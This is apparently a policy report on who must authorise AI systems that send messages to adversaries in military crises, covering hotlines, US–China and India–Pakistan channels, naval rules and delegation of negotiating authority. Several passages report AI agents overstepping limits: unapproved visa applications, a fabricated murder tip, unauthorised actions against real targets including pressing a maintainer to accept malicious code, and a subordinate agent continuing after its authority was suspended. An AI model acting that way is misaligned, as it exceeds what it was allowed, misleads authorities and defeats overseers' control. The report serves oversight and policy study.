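# Human authorisation of AI systems that communicate with adversaries in military crises

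## What has to be approved when an AI system speaks to an adversary

Crisis communication is the exchange of messages between rival governments or armed forces when fighting is likely or has begun. It ranges from a ship's radio call on an open channel to a letter between heads of government. These messages can calm a crisis or make it worse, and some make commitments on a state's behalf, so governments care a good deal about who sends them. AI systems can now write such messages fluently and can send them once engineers connect them to a radio or a mail server. Few existing rules address which person must give approval beforehand and what exactly that person must approve.

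Authorisation here means a decision, by a person with the authority to make it, that a message may be sent or that a negotiator may offer a term. Usually that person's authority is delegated, which means a superior has passed it down within stated limits. For example, a captain may be allowed to warn off an approaching ship but not to discuss where the border runs. The superior remains answerable for how the authority is used. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan (2026), made the same point about his own AI assistant in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*: "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability".

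*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study group's paper on militarised bargaining and crisis diplomacy, uses "AI" for digital or physical systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, with varying degrees of autonomy. This covers both a translation program and a boat that steers itself. "AI agent" is a narrower term. A language model alone can only produce text, while an agent can act on a computer or online, as Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* explains for young readers. Scientific American describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to work through many steps on their own. These tools can allow an agent to send messages.

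An AI system can have a tool without having the authority to use it. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but may not place an order. Likewise, an agent on a naval staff could have a working connection to the other side's headquarters but no authority to propose anything to it.

In an invented case, an uncrewed patrol vessel steered by an AI system collides with a foreign warship. Three messages are possible: a radio safety call, a statement that the manoeuvre was unintended, and a proposal that both sides withdraw their ships. The setting is plausible. Mishra and colleagues describe how the US Navy is introducing uncrewed surface vessels into contested areas, and *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists volatile encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles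 among the ways a state could slide into a war it did not choose.

### Four kinds of message

The three messages after the collision commit the sender to very different things. A fourth kind of message, the threat or reassurance, falls between the statement and the proposal.

A safety or deconfliction call gives the other force practical information, such as a position, a course or a request to keep clear, so that the two forces do not collide or fire on each other by mistake. The sender takes on almost no obligation beyond getting the facts right. Delay is usually the larger danger, because a call that arrives too late cannot prevent the accident.

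A state sends a notification of fact to tell the adversary that something has happened or is about to happen. The state promises nothing, but it risks its credibility, and a false notification is hard to take back once the other side has acted on it. "The manoeuvre was unintended" is phrased as a notification of fact, but to vouch for it someone has to know why the vessel turned, and minutes after a collision perhaps nobody does. The sentence also reassures the other navy about the sender's intentions, and a lawyer might read it as a partial admission of fault.

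A threat or a reassurance is a statement about the sender's own future conduct, such as "Any ship that approaches the wreck will come under fire" or "We will not board your vessel." The sender loses credibility if it does not follow through on either, and an adversary may lower its guard because of a reassurance. In *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on American negotiating, Brewer (2026) treats credibility as an asset that carries over between negotiations, so future counterparts also remember a broken commitment. Whether a promise also legally binds the state depends partly on who made it.

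Offering or accepting terms commits the sender more than any other kind of message. If the foreign navy answers "agreed" to the proposal of mutual withdrawal, it will expect the ships to move. But the commander who has to move them may need them where they are, for reasons nobody near the collision knows.

One transmission can contain all four kinds. For example, a crew or a program could radio that the vessel is disabled, that it did not mean to hit anyone, that others should stay away or face fire, and that it will leave if they leave. An approval rule should therefore sort messages by their content, because a rule that cleared everything on the safety channel would clear the offer along with the position report. This matters particularly for language models, which could easily add an unrequested apology or suggestion to a safety call.

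### Opening contact and agreeing terms

Opening contact means sending an adversary the first message on a matter. Agreeing terms means settling what each side will do. A government can approve opening contact but not agreeing terms, and it has good reasons to give the two decisions to different people.

The first message carries risks even when it contains no offer. Brewer describes an American political habit of denouncing talks with certain adversaries as a reward to them, which pushes early conversations into secret channels. The adversary can also learn from a first message that the sender has noticed something or is worried. Whoever approves it therefore has to judge whether the government should be talking to this party now, and through whom. Brewer thinks Washington is too reluctant to talk to adversaries, and that doing so directly and openly is the best way to find terms that suit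 both sides. Her argument is a reason not to make approval of a first contact too slow or require it from too senior an official.

Approving terms requires different knowledge. Brewer's checklist for negotiators covers the minimum outcome the government could live with, what the adversary cannot give up, and what each side would do if the talks failed. A duty officer may be able to judge that a call is urgent without knowing any of this. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from the island, and the United States stated publicly that it would not invade and secretly agreed to take its own nuclear missiles out of Turkey. Removing the missiles from Turkey affected an ally's territory and the posture of a whole alliance, so an officer whose job was to keep a line open to Moscow could hardly have offered it.

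Governments give negotiators a mandate, which is a set of written instructions on what they may offer, accept and refuse. Brewer wants envoys to have a clear mandate from the president and freedom to shape a deal as the talks go on. In her example of a successful mandate, Zalmay Khalilzad had a dedicated State Department office, intelligence support and frequent coordination led by the National Security Council when he negotiated with the Taliban during the first Trump administration.

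Approving terms does not always require someone more senior than approving contact. If a government has refused for years to speak to an adversary, the first call may need the head of government's consent, while officers could later settle technical details such as a safe distance between ships. These are inferences from human negotiation. Brewer sets no rule for an AI system that initiates contact itself.

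In WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a public-radio report from May 2025, Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that AIs might eventually "start the negotiation themselves" and leave the final pieces to people. This assumes that little is at stake in the opening, which may be right for routine bargaining over, say, tariffs. It seems doubtful in a crisis, because the adversary learns what to expect from the opening offer, and the person who takes over at the end has to work with whatever the AI has already proposed. If the patrol vessel's operator let an agent open by proposing mutual withdrawal, the foreign navy could quote the proposal back before any admiral had seen it.

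### Three roles for an AI system

An AI system can take part in sending a message in three ways, which differ in what a person decides and when.

In the most cautious arrangement, the system drafts messages but has no connection to the channel, so a person has to send them. In the second, called per-message approval, the system is connected to the channel but must wait for a person to approve each message before sending it. In the third, called standing authorisation, a person authorises a defined class of messages in advance, and the system sends messages within those limits without waiting.

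Erskine and Miller make a similar distinction for decisions to go to war, between systems that act autonomously and "decision-support systems", whose outputs inform the people who make the final decision. Drafting and per-message approval belong with decision support, and standing authorisation belongs mostly with autonomy. The fit is imperfect because the officer who wrote the limits did make a decision. But the officer was deciding about a type of message before the crisis, when nobody could know which ship would be hit or what the other side would be thinking.

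Drafting and per-message approval both require a person to approve a text, but they fail differently. When a drafting tool goes wrong, the bad draft stays on the screen unless a person sends it. A system that is already connected to the adversary depends on its approval gate working every time. Both arrangements are also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Erskine and Miller think fluent language models make this bias worse, because users credit them with a capacity for truth-seeking and careful judgment that the models only imitate. An officer with a well-phrased statement on the screen and a foreign warship on the radar may approve the statement in a few seconds, after checking little more than its grammar.

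Standing authorisation is given in advance, so nobody has to approve a message in a hurry. It best suits the safety call, whose content is predictable and whose value lies in speed. Revoking it is harder. Another opinion article, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority after finding bad data. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a subordinate agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. The same fault would be worse in one respect in a system that sends crisis messages, because the adversary would keep receiving apparently official messages from a state that believes it has stopped sending them.

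### How governments use AI in diplomacy now

The publicly described uses of AI in diplomacy are limited to drafting and helping negotiators prepare. WBHM reports that foreign ministries use AI tools for routine work such as speech-writing, that the US State and Defense departments are experimenting with their own systems, and that Britain is working on AI for planning negotiation scenarios. The State Department also uses such tools to translate documents and summarise information, according to a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*. Balakrishnan's assistant, which he built on open-source software, turns speeches and transcripts into a searchable database, according to the same column in Business Standard (2026).

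The best-documented work on peace agreements comes from the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. With funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the lab has tried out models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on questions of war and peace. WBHM reports that, for its series on ending the war in Ukraine, the lab trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles that set out each side's position. The model looks for areas where the two sides might agree. According to CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, the researchers collected documents on past peace negotiations and arranged their questions in an order meant to follow real decision-making, because they think a general model is only as useful as the material and questions it receives.

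Some outputs show why that preparation matters. WBHM reports that when the lab's researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, it took "deterrence" to mean policing and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Any reader would catch that error, but a subtler misreading of a term like "withdraw" or "disengage" in a draft to a foreign navy might get through.

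On the other side of that war, the Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev has also recommended AI to negotiators. He told a conference in November 2026 that a negotiator can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like and then how the text could better reflect Russia's position, according to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*. He also stressed that people must check the results, according to Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам*. Dmitriev is one of the Kremlin's main contacts with American envoys on Ukraine, but he did not say whether he had used such tools in those talks, Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes.

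Most people who write about these tools want them to keep their current supporting role. Zia and Waks (2025), in *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, describe negotiation support systems, which model bargaining scenarios and simulate an opponent's positions, as support tools and not autonomous negotiators. Brewer accepts AI only as an input to a process that people control, and warns that an adversary could tamper with the tool's inputs or break in and read a government's plans. For mediators, CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation* identifies neutrality, confidentiality and the mediator's own control as the things at risk. Armed forces could use classified systems differently.

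### Reported cases of unapproved contact

A short search of the web and the news found no reports of an AI system contacting a foreign military on its own. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since both governments would have reasons to keep it secret.

The nearest reported case is civilian. A test model from the AI company Anthropic submitted 20 visa applications to a live US State Department website, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department processed none of them, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* adds that the forms were incomplete. PJ Media also reports that, during a test, another Claude model found a site collecting tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, made up a sighting near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the tip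 before detectives saw it. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content for its task, with no aim of misleading anyone. In this report's terms, the tip was a false notification of fact to a public authority, and no person had approved it.

Agents have also written to strangers in pursuit of a goal. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test in which agents took unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs. One agent, according to Eurasia Review, used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of how products behave in ordinary use. Other recent incidents involved intrusion more than communication. TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI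 accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes one in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics system.

The military case that came closest to a clash involved no reported message to the adversary. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried material for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials realised that the claim was false, according to CNN's unnamed sources, cited in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that an analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot had reached its conclusion by combining public sources with secret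 signals intelligence. If an officer had radioed the ship to demand that it stop and hand over its nuclear cargo, a person would have written, approved and sent a message based on a chatbot's false claim.

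## The channels between rival militaries and who may use them

Rival states keep standing channels at several levels, from a text link between presidents down to a radio frequency that any ship can use. The channels differ in who may send the first message, who has to answer and how the receiver knows the sender is genuine. Governments wrote nearly all the rules before AI systems could write or speak fluently, so whether an AI system may use a channel must mostly be inferred from what the rules require of officials, commanders and crews.

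### Links between heads of government

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link "for use in time of emergency", according to the memorandum excerpted in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *USSR and United States of America* (1970). Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The first hotline used teleprinters, not telephones, and each side wrote in its own language.

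Either leader could use the hotline to start an exchange on any subject. To authenticate its messages, each side encoded them with single-use key tapes that the embassies delivered in advance. A message that decoded properly had come from the other terminal, but the tapes could not show who had written it. In the hotline's first serious use, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, Moscow asked whether President Johnson was standing by the machine.

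Even the operators affected what that exchange conveyed. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington advising Johnson during the war, later recalled that the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Premier Alexei Kosygin. They were told "Comrade Kosygin", and Johnson's reply went out with that greeting. The Soviet ambassador told Thompson afterwards that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. A language model that polishes a leader's draft could easily cause a similar misunderstanding.

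The 1963 memorandum implies that a person receives the message, since somebody must deliver it to a head of government. It has no rule on who composes the text, so a leader could approve an AI-written message without violating it.

Later agreements changed the equipment more than the principle. A 1971 agreement added satellite circuits, and under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, each government's designated agencies had to agree before the old circuits were retired. Fax machines followed in 1984 so that leaders could send maps and charts. China and the United States chose a telephone when they announced "a secure presidential phone-link" in April 1998, according to War on the Rocks. On a telephone, leaders must speak for themselves and the other side can recognise their voices, although AI voice cloning has made this check less reliable than it was in 1998.

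### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Much of the communication between nuclear powers is routine, and no president needs to approve each message. Under an agreement of September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to handle these routine messages. In a working paper on the centres' history, Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) describe them as a secure, always open channel for messages about arms control treaties and related measures.

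Each centre acts for its government and under its control. It transmits the kinds of notification that the two governments have listed, and their content is largely fixed. Under a 1988 agreement that Russian Life (2009) describes, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year.

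The person who sends such a notice decides very little, because someone else has planned the launch and a treaty already obliges the government to announce it. This arrangement is close to a standing authorisation, and it has proved fairly durable. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it stopped that treaty's notifications but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

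This channel would be the easiest to automate. The 1987 agreement, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, requires each government to staff its centre "as they deem appropriate, so as to ensure their normal functioning". The word "staff" implies people, but the article sets no minimum number and does not require staff to read each notice, so a program could probably fill in and send the form without breaching it. Mistakes would still be serious, because a notice with the wrong date could make a planned test look like a surprise launch.

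The centres also carry messages that no treaty requires. A 1988 White House statement archived by the American Presidency Project mentions "good will" notifications, and in 2013 the American and Russian presidents agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used that arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The warning used the same system as the launch notices, but officials had to write it for the occasion and get someone senior to approve it. A government that automated the centre would need to keep such messages out of the automated part.

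### The US–China defence telephone link

The Pentagon and China's defence ministry agreed in February 2008 to set up a telephone link. A later annex, the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), is unusually explicit about who may speak. In ordinary times, agencies that the two ministries have authorised propose a call in writing with 48 hours' notice. The proposal gives the reason for the call, a requested time, and the name and title of the official or officer who will speak at each end. The other side accepts or declines in writing within 24 hours.

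During a crisis, either side may request a call without notice. If the person requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else, including someone more junior, and if the secure line fails they should consider an ordinary one. But the annex's target is only to complete a call "preferably within 48 hours" of the proposal, which would be slow for the collision in the invented case, where the two navies would want to talk within minutes. The annex is also voluntary, and either side may refuse a call in writing.

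The exchange of names partly serves as authentication, since each ministry knows whom to expect. It also nearly rules out an AI speaker, because an AI agent is neither an official nor an officer and has no title to enter on the form. An AI agent could still draft the proposal for an authorised agency to issue. The annex does not limit what the two speakers may say or agree to once connected, so each side must set those limits in its own instructions.

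Theatre commanders, who direct forces across a whole region, also talk to each other. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the US command for the Indo-Pacific, held a video call in September 2024 with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026). In late summer 2026, he met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait. These conversations are useful because commanders at this level can change how their own ships and aircraft behave, but political leaders can end them at any time. Beijing halted the commanders' calls, along with meetings on defence policy and maritime safety, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore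 US-China defence dialogues* (2023).

### Why American calls to China go unanswered

American officials have complained about silence from Beijing for decades. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island, Chinese officials took hours to return the US ambassador's calls. The Biden administration later made crisis links a priority, and its Indo-Pacific coordinator, Kurt Campbell, urged Chinese leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management, as the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports. In February 2023 an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but Beijing refused.

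Many American officials and scholars attribute the silence to a lack of authority. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. In their view, an officer who answers the phone before the leadership has settled its position has nothing he is allowed to say, and improvising could end his career. The defence minister represents the PLA to foreigners but does not command its operations, which is apparently why Austin first tried in 2021 to reach a vice-chairman of the commission instead.

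China itself gives political reasons for refusing talks. Its defence ministry said in February 2023 that the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue by shooting down the balloon. When the defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin in November 2024, the ministry blamed American conduct over Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first breakdown in the talks for a year. Dong's predecessor, Li Shangfu, had gone further. He argued at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. By that argument, a dependable hotline mainly makes it safer for the Americans to operate close to the Chinese coast.

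Lack of authority seems to explain the delay in 2001 well, since officials were probably waiting for instructions. It explains less about 2023 and 2024, when someone with authority had evidently decided to refuse. AI would help little in either situation. An automated system in Beijing could acknowledge a call at once, but it could not give a position the leadership had not yet reached. If the silence is meant as a protest, repeated calls from an American AI agent might look like pressure.

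### Where the US–China arrangements stand

Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts, and in 2024 the Pentagon welcomed plans for a crisis communication group, according to DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist*. The group met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. China's defence ministry, in a statement carried by Global Times (2026), called this the group's fourth meeting. *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, called it the first and traced the group to the September summit between Xi and President Trump. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2024 plans.

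Neither delegation was very senior. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a PLA bureau for the Americas and Oceania. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American account. The Pentagon gave no details of those channels.

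The more important document is a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published on 26 September, reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible". The list also included a separate channel for AI incidents. Diário de Notícias noted that American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum.

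The two sides do not appear to have signed it. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A week later a reporter asked China's defence ministry whether it would welcome a visit by the US defence secretary. The spokesman referred to regular dialogue between the two militaries and announced no agreement, according to 中国军网's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) repeated a November report that the militaries were still working to finalise the text and that progress had been slow.

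Washington seems to be causing at least some of the delay. Three people told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. One of the three people thought Beijing wanted to finish it while the Americans were divided over how far to take cooperation with China. A Chinese analyst quoted in the same report considered the working group too junior, and thought the existing arrangements could handle a close pass between two aircraft but not a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

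Pentagon officials are more upbeat. Alvaro Smith, who oversees China policy at the Pentagon, said in July 2026 that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The number of meetings supports him, but regular meetings are not much evidence that someone will answer a call in a crisis. According to the US military journal The Watch, Politico judged that an earlier round of talks, in 2024 and 2025, had not produced a reliable crisis link either between the most senior leaders or between forces at sea and in the air.

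### The India–Pakistan call of 10 May 2025

A dedicated line connects the directors general of military operations of India and Pakistan, the army officers who oversee operations on each side. Their staffs normally speak on it every week. In May 2025 the two countries used it to agree to stop a four-day conflict. The conflict began on 7 May, when India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery.

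At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, Major General Kashif Abdullah of Pakistan called Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai of India. They agreed that both sides would stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 17:00, and that they would speak again on 12 May. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced these terms the same evening. India's foreign ministry later said that Pakistan's high commission had asked it for the call at 12:37, and that the Pakistani side had technical trouble connecting to the hotline.

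It is less clear who had approved the halt. Neither general could plausibly have ended the fighting on his own authority. US Vice-President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been speaking to both countries' political leaders, and President Trump announced a ceasefire before either government did. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that July that other governments had told India that Pakistan was ready to stop, and that India had insisted that the request come through the military operations channel. Pakistan's military spokesman denied that his country had ever asked for a ceasefire and said that India had asked first. Neither government has published its general's instructions, so the evidence of political approval is mostly these partly conflicting accounts.

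Jaishankar's account shows why the identity of the caller can matter as much as the message. He says India already knew that Pakistan was willing to stop fighting. It wanted a Pakistani general to say so directly, partly because it rejects outside mediation in its disputes with Pakistan. A message from an AI agent, even a properly authorised one, would not have met that demand. The two men could also pass the order to stop down their own chains of command, which mattered because the fighting was due to stop in less than an hour and a half.

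The hotline did not guarantee a useful conversation. Ghai said that he contacted his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain India's action, but that the Pakistani side brusquely turned him down. Three days later the two officers settled the terms of a halt in one conversation. Within hours India accused Pakistan of violating it, and Ghai complained over the hotline the next day.

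### Deconfliction lines

A deconfliction line connects the officers who run current operations on each side. The United States and Russia set one up for Syria in October 2015, after Russian aircraft began flying in the same airspace as an American-led coalition. It linked the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar with the Russian air base at Hmeimim. Officers at either end could call, normally through interpreters, to discuss where and when their forces would operate. They had no authority to discuss the future of Syria. The two governments never published the full memorandum on the line, so its exact wording about the people using it is not public.

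An engagement near Deir ez-Zor in February 2018 shows how much depended on what the officer at the other end of the line knew and was allowed to admit. American commanders saw a force gathering near a base where US troops were working with local allies, and called the Russians to ask whether any of their people were there. The Russian officers said none were. The Americans then bombed the attackers, many of whom turned out to be Russian mercenaries. Humans on both sides talked by phone before, during and after the strikes. An AI translator or caller might have relayed the question faster, but the answer would have been the same.

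The two countries opened another line in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, between the US European Command and the Russian defence ministry. That November, a US official told Reuters that the Americans had used it once, apart from daily tests by staff. An AI system could run such tests safely enough, and it could also pass on positions and times under a standing authorisation.

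### Rules between ships

At sea, the officer on the bridge often has to communicate with a rival ship without first asking for permission. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other, to use agreed signals to show their intentions when they manoeuvre close together, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at one another. Each navy must also give several days' warning of dangerous activities such as missile firings. Captains can signal their manoeuvres to each other directly, but the two sides exchange information about incidents, including complaints, through naval attachés at their embassies.

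This agreement is more clearly written for crewed ships and aircraft than any other text discussed here. It defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and by a crew under naval discipline, and it covers only "manned" military aircraft. On a strict reading, an uncrewed patrol vessel falls outside it. The US Navy's current legal handbook defines a warship more loosely and accepts that officers and crew may work remotely, but other navies need not agree.

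In 2014 the navies of the Western Pacific, including those of China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The voluntary code gives ships that meet by chance safety procedures, radio channels, and short standard phrases with code letters, so that crews with no common language can tell each other what they are doing. Its advice on avoiding provocative actions is addressed to the "prudent commander". The standard phrases would suit a machine well because they leave little room for improvisation.

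China and the United States also have their own rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters. At talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, officers from both sides reviewed how well they had followed these rules, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The talks are held under a 1998 maritime agreement and would be a natural place to settle how uncrewed vessels should answer a hail, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the two sides have discussed it.

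Authentication is weakest at this level. Anyone with a marine radio can speak on the common channels and claim to be a warship. In January 2008, while Iranian speedboats were manoeuvring around three American warships in the Strait of Hormuz, someone threatened over the radio that the ships would explode. The US Navy later conceded that it did not know where the transmission came from, and some suspected a prankster well known to sailors in the Gulf. A prankster with a language model and a synthetic voice could now hold a fluent conversation in naval English.

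### An uncrewed vessel that receives a radio call

In recorded incidents, ships' crews have usually communicated on behalf of uncrewed vessels. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines. The crew of the drone's mother ship, USNS *Bowditch*, radioed to ask for it back. The Chinese sailors acknowledged the call but sailed away, and China returned the drone five days later. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took an American sail drone in tow in the Gulf and let it go after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

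An uncrewed vessel with no crewed ship nearby has fewer options. The simplest is to relay the call to an officer ashore, who answers through the vessel's own radio. The other navy then talks to a human and may never notice that the officer is not on board. This requires a satellite link, which an adversary may well be jamming, and an officer who is not busy monitoring many other vessels.

The vessel could also play a fixed message, which might identify it as an uncrewed vessel of a named navy, state its course and speed, and give contact details for the officer responsible for it. This is a standing authorisation for a safety call, and the navy's lawyers can check every word before the vessel leaves port. But the other ship's crew may ask something the message does not cover, such as whether the vessel will turn back.

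The main reason to be careful with a language model is that it could answer that question. "We will turn back" is a commitment about the vessel's conduct, and perhaps a concession about who controls the water it is in. A model connected to the radio could say this within a second in a convincing voice, and the foreign captain could not tell whether any officer had agreed to it. If a navy installs one at all, it would be sensible to let the model interpret incoming speech and choose among approved replies, and to leave anything else to a person.

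A fourth possibility is for an uncrewed vessel to stay silent. It could still signal and manoeuvre as the international collision regulations require, because they rely on lights, shapes and sound signals rather than speech. But crews draw conclusions from silence. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after getting no reply to its radio challenges. It had sent many of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and the pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them. Similarly, a warship's crew may hail an uncrewed vessel without knowing that nobody is aboard.

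## How authority to speak is delegated down a chain of command

An officer ashore who answers the radio for an uncrewed vessel speaks with authority delegated from higher up the chain of command. In the United States, that authority starts with the president, and written rules limit how far down it can be delegated and what each holder may do with it. The main rules on negotiation date from 2006 and 2019, so they predate AI systems that can hold a fluent conversation.

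### From the president to a subordinate commander

The president represents the nation in foreign affairs and commands the armed forces. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its internal manual, lists both roles among the constitutional sources of the president's power to make international agreements. Command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, such as Admiral Paparo in the Indo-Pacific. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, advises and passes on orders but does not command forces.

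Authority to negotiate with foreign governments is delegated more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5530.03 International Agreements* (2019) assigns the secretary's power to negotiate and conclude agreements to particular offices by subject. Combatant commanders, acting through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, have this power for combined exercises, humanitarian operations and small emergency deployments, among other things, and the director of the National Security Agency has it for signals intelligence. A commander with this power still needs a legal basis for what the agreement promises and, if it will bind the United States under international law, specific authorisation from the State Department.

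A commander who holds one of these powers needs prior written consent from above to delegate it to a deputy. That consent may cover a whole category of agreements. Whoever delegates the power can attach limits, change them later or take the power back. The Department of the Air Force, for example, has let the heads of its major commands negotiate agreements except on matters of policy significance. Lower levels of command usually start with no authority. Under U.S. Forces Korea's *International Agreement*, its components may not open negotiations, present a draft or make a unilateral commitment to any foreign government until they have specific authority.

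A superior who delegates authority to speak remains responsible, as US Army doctrine confirms. The subordinate is also accountable and can be punished for ignoring the limits on that authority. Each delegation between people therefore adds another responsible person.

### Approval to negotiate

Before American officials negotiate a treaty or another significant agreement, they need written approval under the Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 State Department circular. The office that wants to negotiate sends a memorandum, with a legal analysis and any draft text, to the secretary of state or an official who holds the secretary's authority. Lawyers, the congressional liaison office and other interested agencies clear the memorandum first. Approval to negotiate does not include approval to sign, though an office may request both at once. Under the State Department's instructions to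 negotiators, even full powers, the document that names a person as able to represent a state in making a treaty, are not final permission to sign.

The procedure allows blanket authorisations for a series of agreements that follow a more or less standard formula. The manual's examples include educational exchanges and weather stations. Blanket authorisations are the closest equivalent to a standing authorisation in American negotiating practice, but a proposal to a rival navy after a collision would hardly qualify for one.

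The Pentagon's instruction defines negotiation broadly enough to cover much of what an AI agent might say. Negotiation means communicating a position or an offer "by any means", in enough detail that the other side's acceptance would produce an international agreement. An offer counts even if it is conditional on later approval. If the patrol vessel's agent radioed a detailed plan for mutual withdrawal and added that an admiral would have to confirm it, the Navy might already have negotiated without authority. That would depend on whether both sides would have intended the agreement to be legally binding, since the definition covers only binding agreements.

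The Pentagon exempts exploratory talks as long as nobody presents a text and everyone understands that nothing said will commit either side. The State Department requires written authority even for exploratory discussions about a significant agreement. Because language models are good at drafting, one told to explore an idea could easily go beyond the Pentagon's exemption by turning the idea into draft wording.

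A bargain with an adversary would also need senior approval. The under secretary of defense for policy, or a designated official, must approve in advance any negotiation with "policy significance", which includes anything that could significantly affect relations with another government. The instruction also forbids any part of the Pentagon to make a unilateral commitment to a foreign government, even orally, unless its lawyers agree. It does not specify when a manoeuvring signal becomes a commitment. Read literally, it would stop a captain from telling a foreign warship that he is about to turn back, though presumably nobody reads it that way, because navies could not operate under such a rule.

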